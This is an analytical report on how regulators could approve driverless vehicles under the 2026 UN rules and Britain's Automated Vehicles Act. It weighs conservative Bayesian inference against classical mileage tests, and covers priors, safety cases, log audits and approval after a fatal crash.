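In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

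Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft. The authorities may also ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests.

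The draft requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but there are no official crash statistics for such drivers. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would require each manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies that level of safety. The manufacturer could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with descriptions of good driving behaviour.

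CBI needs a numerical benchmark. One rough way to get one is to take the 2013 American traffic death rate and remove the 31% of deaths that involved alcohol-impaired drivers. If we ignore the few miles those drivers covered, the rate falls to 0.75 per 100 million miles. The classical requirement then rises from 275 million to about 400 million miles without a death, and the CBI requirement at θ = 0.9 rises from 69 million to 100 million. Removing tired and distracted drivers too would raise both requirements further.

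The draft guidance on the UN rules says little about statistics. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed in April 2026 that manufacturers be encouraged to use calculations to justify the number of participants in user trials. A companion proposal on tests of the fallback response removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Both proposals concern trials of a particular function, and neither addresses how much driving would support a claim about deaths.

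Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Crash statistics could directly support the aim of safer roads, because it concerns an average over all traffic. The aim of matching careful and competent drivers has the same problem as the UN benchmark. In 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

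### Where a CBI result would fit in a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as that a vehicle is safe enough within its operational design domain. Authors divide this claim into smaller ones until evidence supports each. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, authors record and answer *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The approach also gives probabilistic models a larger role.

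Popov's outline of such a case for autonomous vehicles uses the results of a probabilistic model as evidence and requires a separate argument to justify trust in the model. A CBI result would need this kind of argument for each of its inputs and assumptions.

| Claim behind the CBI result | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The stated prior confidence is justified | Proof that the monitor is fault-free, records of similar systems | The monitor depends on a learned detector |
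| The failure count is complete | Audited logs, police reports | The developer overlooked some failures |
| The test represents future use | Mileage in each operating condition | The service expands to rainier cities |
| Failures are independent enough | Tests on many separate drives | Errors come in runs, as in low sun |
| One system produced the whole record | Software version numbers | An update changed the detector |
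| The failure rate measures harm | A model linking errors to injuries | Nobody has measured how often errors injure people |

The last row matters most for a learned component. Salako and Muhammad map their theorems onto a software development process like the one in ISO 26262, but they say their examples do not yet connect a component's error rate to the safety of the whole vehicle.

Doubts about these supporting claims lower the final confidence. Suppose that, after seeing the data, an assessor is 98% sure that all the assumptions hold. To be 95% confident overall, even if the safety claim is false whenever an assumption fails, the assessor needs 96.9% confidence from the CBI calculation. At θ = 0.9, that takes 117 million miles without a death instead of 69 million. If the assessor is only 95% sure of the assumptions, no amount of driving can guarantee 95% confidence overall.

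Whoever writes a safety case must also avoid counting evidence twice. If a proof that the monitor is fault-free raised θ from 0.5 to 0.9, that proof has already contributed to the CBI result and cannot also serve as independent confirmation of the same claim.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which Salako and Muhammad cite, applies Assurance 2.0 to vehicles whose driving software is largely learned. It divides the argument into three parts, covering requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. A CBI result would fit into the verification and validation part, and data from driving after deployment could update it. Three researchers co-wrote both this paper and the study of winter and summer driving, so the two lines of research already overlap.

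### Has anyone used CBI to approve a system?

There appears to be no public record of a regulator, independent assessor or developer using a CBI result to approve a deployed system in nuclear protection, rail or road vehicles, though private assessments may exist. The Sizewell B reactor inspired the method, but its regulators made their decision long before the 2011 paper. The vehicle studies use published mileage or invented records, and the robots that ran CBI on board did so in simulation.

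Developers publish other kinds of evidence. Waymo's crash comparisons use classical confidence intervals, which need no prior. Waymo and Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, have published outlines of their safety cases. The outlines show which subjects the companies consider before a release, but outsiders cannot check the full argument because most of the supporting evidence is private.

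A CBI claim would add a requirement that the company disclose how confident it was in the vehicle before the test, and why. A company that had already driven far enough to pass a classical test would gain little from CBI. One with a short driving record would gain more, but would have to persuade others to accept its prior.

### Who should state the prior?

Under the EU rules, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria and declares that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority then spot-checks whether the argument is logical and the validation plan is sound. A manufacturer using CBI under these rules would normally propose its own θ.

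That gives it a reason to be optimistic. In the EU example, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 saves 22 million hours of driving. Legal penalties may not deter such optimism well. The British Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false information, but proving that somebody misstated a degree of belief is much harder than proving that they hid a failed test.

An independent panel could set θ after reading the developer's evidence. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although the panel would still depend on the developer's documents and engineers. The regulator could also publish in advance a maximum θ for each type of evidence, so that companies with similar evidence received similar credit. However, regulators have little data for setting these maximums, since nobody knows how many vehicles with a well-verified monitor meet a goal a hundred times stricter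 than human driving.

A cap of 0.49 would be simple and cautious, because a failure-free CBI test would then never be shorter than the 95% classical test when the goal is a hundred times stricter than the bound. But the cap would remove the reduction in test driving that makes CBI attractive to developers.

### Checking the data

Deaths are much easier to audit than a monitor's errors because police and hospitals keep their own records. The EU rules require a vehicle to record events such as detected collisions, emergency operation and system failures, together with the software version, which would let an assessor separate the evidence by version. But the recommended storage is only 2,500 timestamps, meant to cover six months. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second would fill that in about four minutes if it logged them all, so claims about its error rate would depend on the developer's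 own, much larger logs.

Spot checks cannot establish that such a log is complete. Suppose a developer reports a few errors in 50,000 decisions and has overlooked five more. An auditor who rechecks 300 decisions at random has a 3% chance of finding any of the five. For a 95% chance, the auditor must recheck about 22,500 decisions. The auditor could do better by looking first at hard braking and near-collisions, but might then miss errors that led to neither.

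The EU lets a manufacturer keep confidential analysis on its own premises if the authority can inspect it. This could give an auditor enough access to recalculate a CBI result, but the public could not do so, and other researchers could not check how the company had classified doubtful cases.

### What happens to approval after a death?

Regulators usually investigate the cause of a serious crash before they decide whether to restrict or withdraw approval, but CBI counts every event that fits the definition chosen beforehand, even if the vehicle would also have been hit while parked. The approval therefore has to state whether it covers all deaths or only those the automated system could have prevented. If the developer is allowed to narrow the definition after a crash, the count will be too low.

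If approval depended on CBI confidence staying above 95%, one death could suspend approval for decades. In the EU example, suppose θ is 0.9 and the floor is 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ deaths per hour, which is the earlier 10⁻¹⁵ per mile at 30 miles per hour. After one death, the fleet would need a total of 158 million hours, with no further deaths, to regain 95% confidence. That would take the 1,500 vehicles 24 years. A classical test designed to allow one death would take 47 million hours, or about seven years.

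A regulator could not reasonably apply such a rule to a large fleet, because even a vehicle ten times safer than the EU criterion has a 26% chance of at least one death in 30 million hours. Before deployment, the developer and regulator should agree on the extra beliefs that would apply after a failure, such as the chance that the vehicle misses its goal but still meets the bound. They should also agree on when an investigation would suspend approval regardless of the statistics, since a single crash can reveal a serious design fault.

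### The case for a classical rule

A regulator has good reasons to prefer a classical test. It can publish one required distance for every company, and no company can shorten that distance by claiming more confidence in its system. Because the test doesn't use a prior, nobody has to agree on one, and a company that fails cannot claim that the regulator underestimated its engineers. These advantages are substantial for public approval, where companies compete and may go to court.

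Defenders of CBI can reply that the classical rule also contains judgements. The proven-in-use route in ISO 26262 accepts 70% confidence, which requires only 40% as many failure-free hours as 95% confidence. Regulators also have to decide which human drivers to use as the benchmark and which software versions count as the same system. More importantly, a new manufacturer cannot drive 30 million hours before it enters the market. If the authority approves the vehicle anyway because its design and simulations look good, it relies on prior confidence without having to state it.

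A regulator might use CBI to approve a limited fleet after 7.5 million hours without a death, then remove the limit only when the record reaches the 30 million hours that the classical method requires. If the first hours were driven in another country, the assessor would also have to justify believing that the vehicle is no less safe on the new roads.

If the regulator's prior was wrong and the vehicle was exactly at the EU criterion, the fleet would cause about two deaths on average in the 22 million hours between the two stages, as would manual driving at the same rate. A vehicle ten times worse would cause about 22 deaths if nobody intervened. But the first would come after one million hours on average, so the regulator would probably have time to stop the fleet before most of the others.
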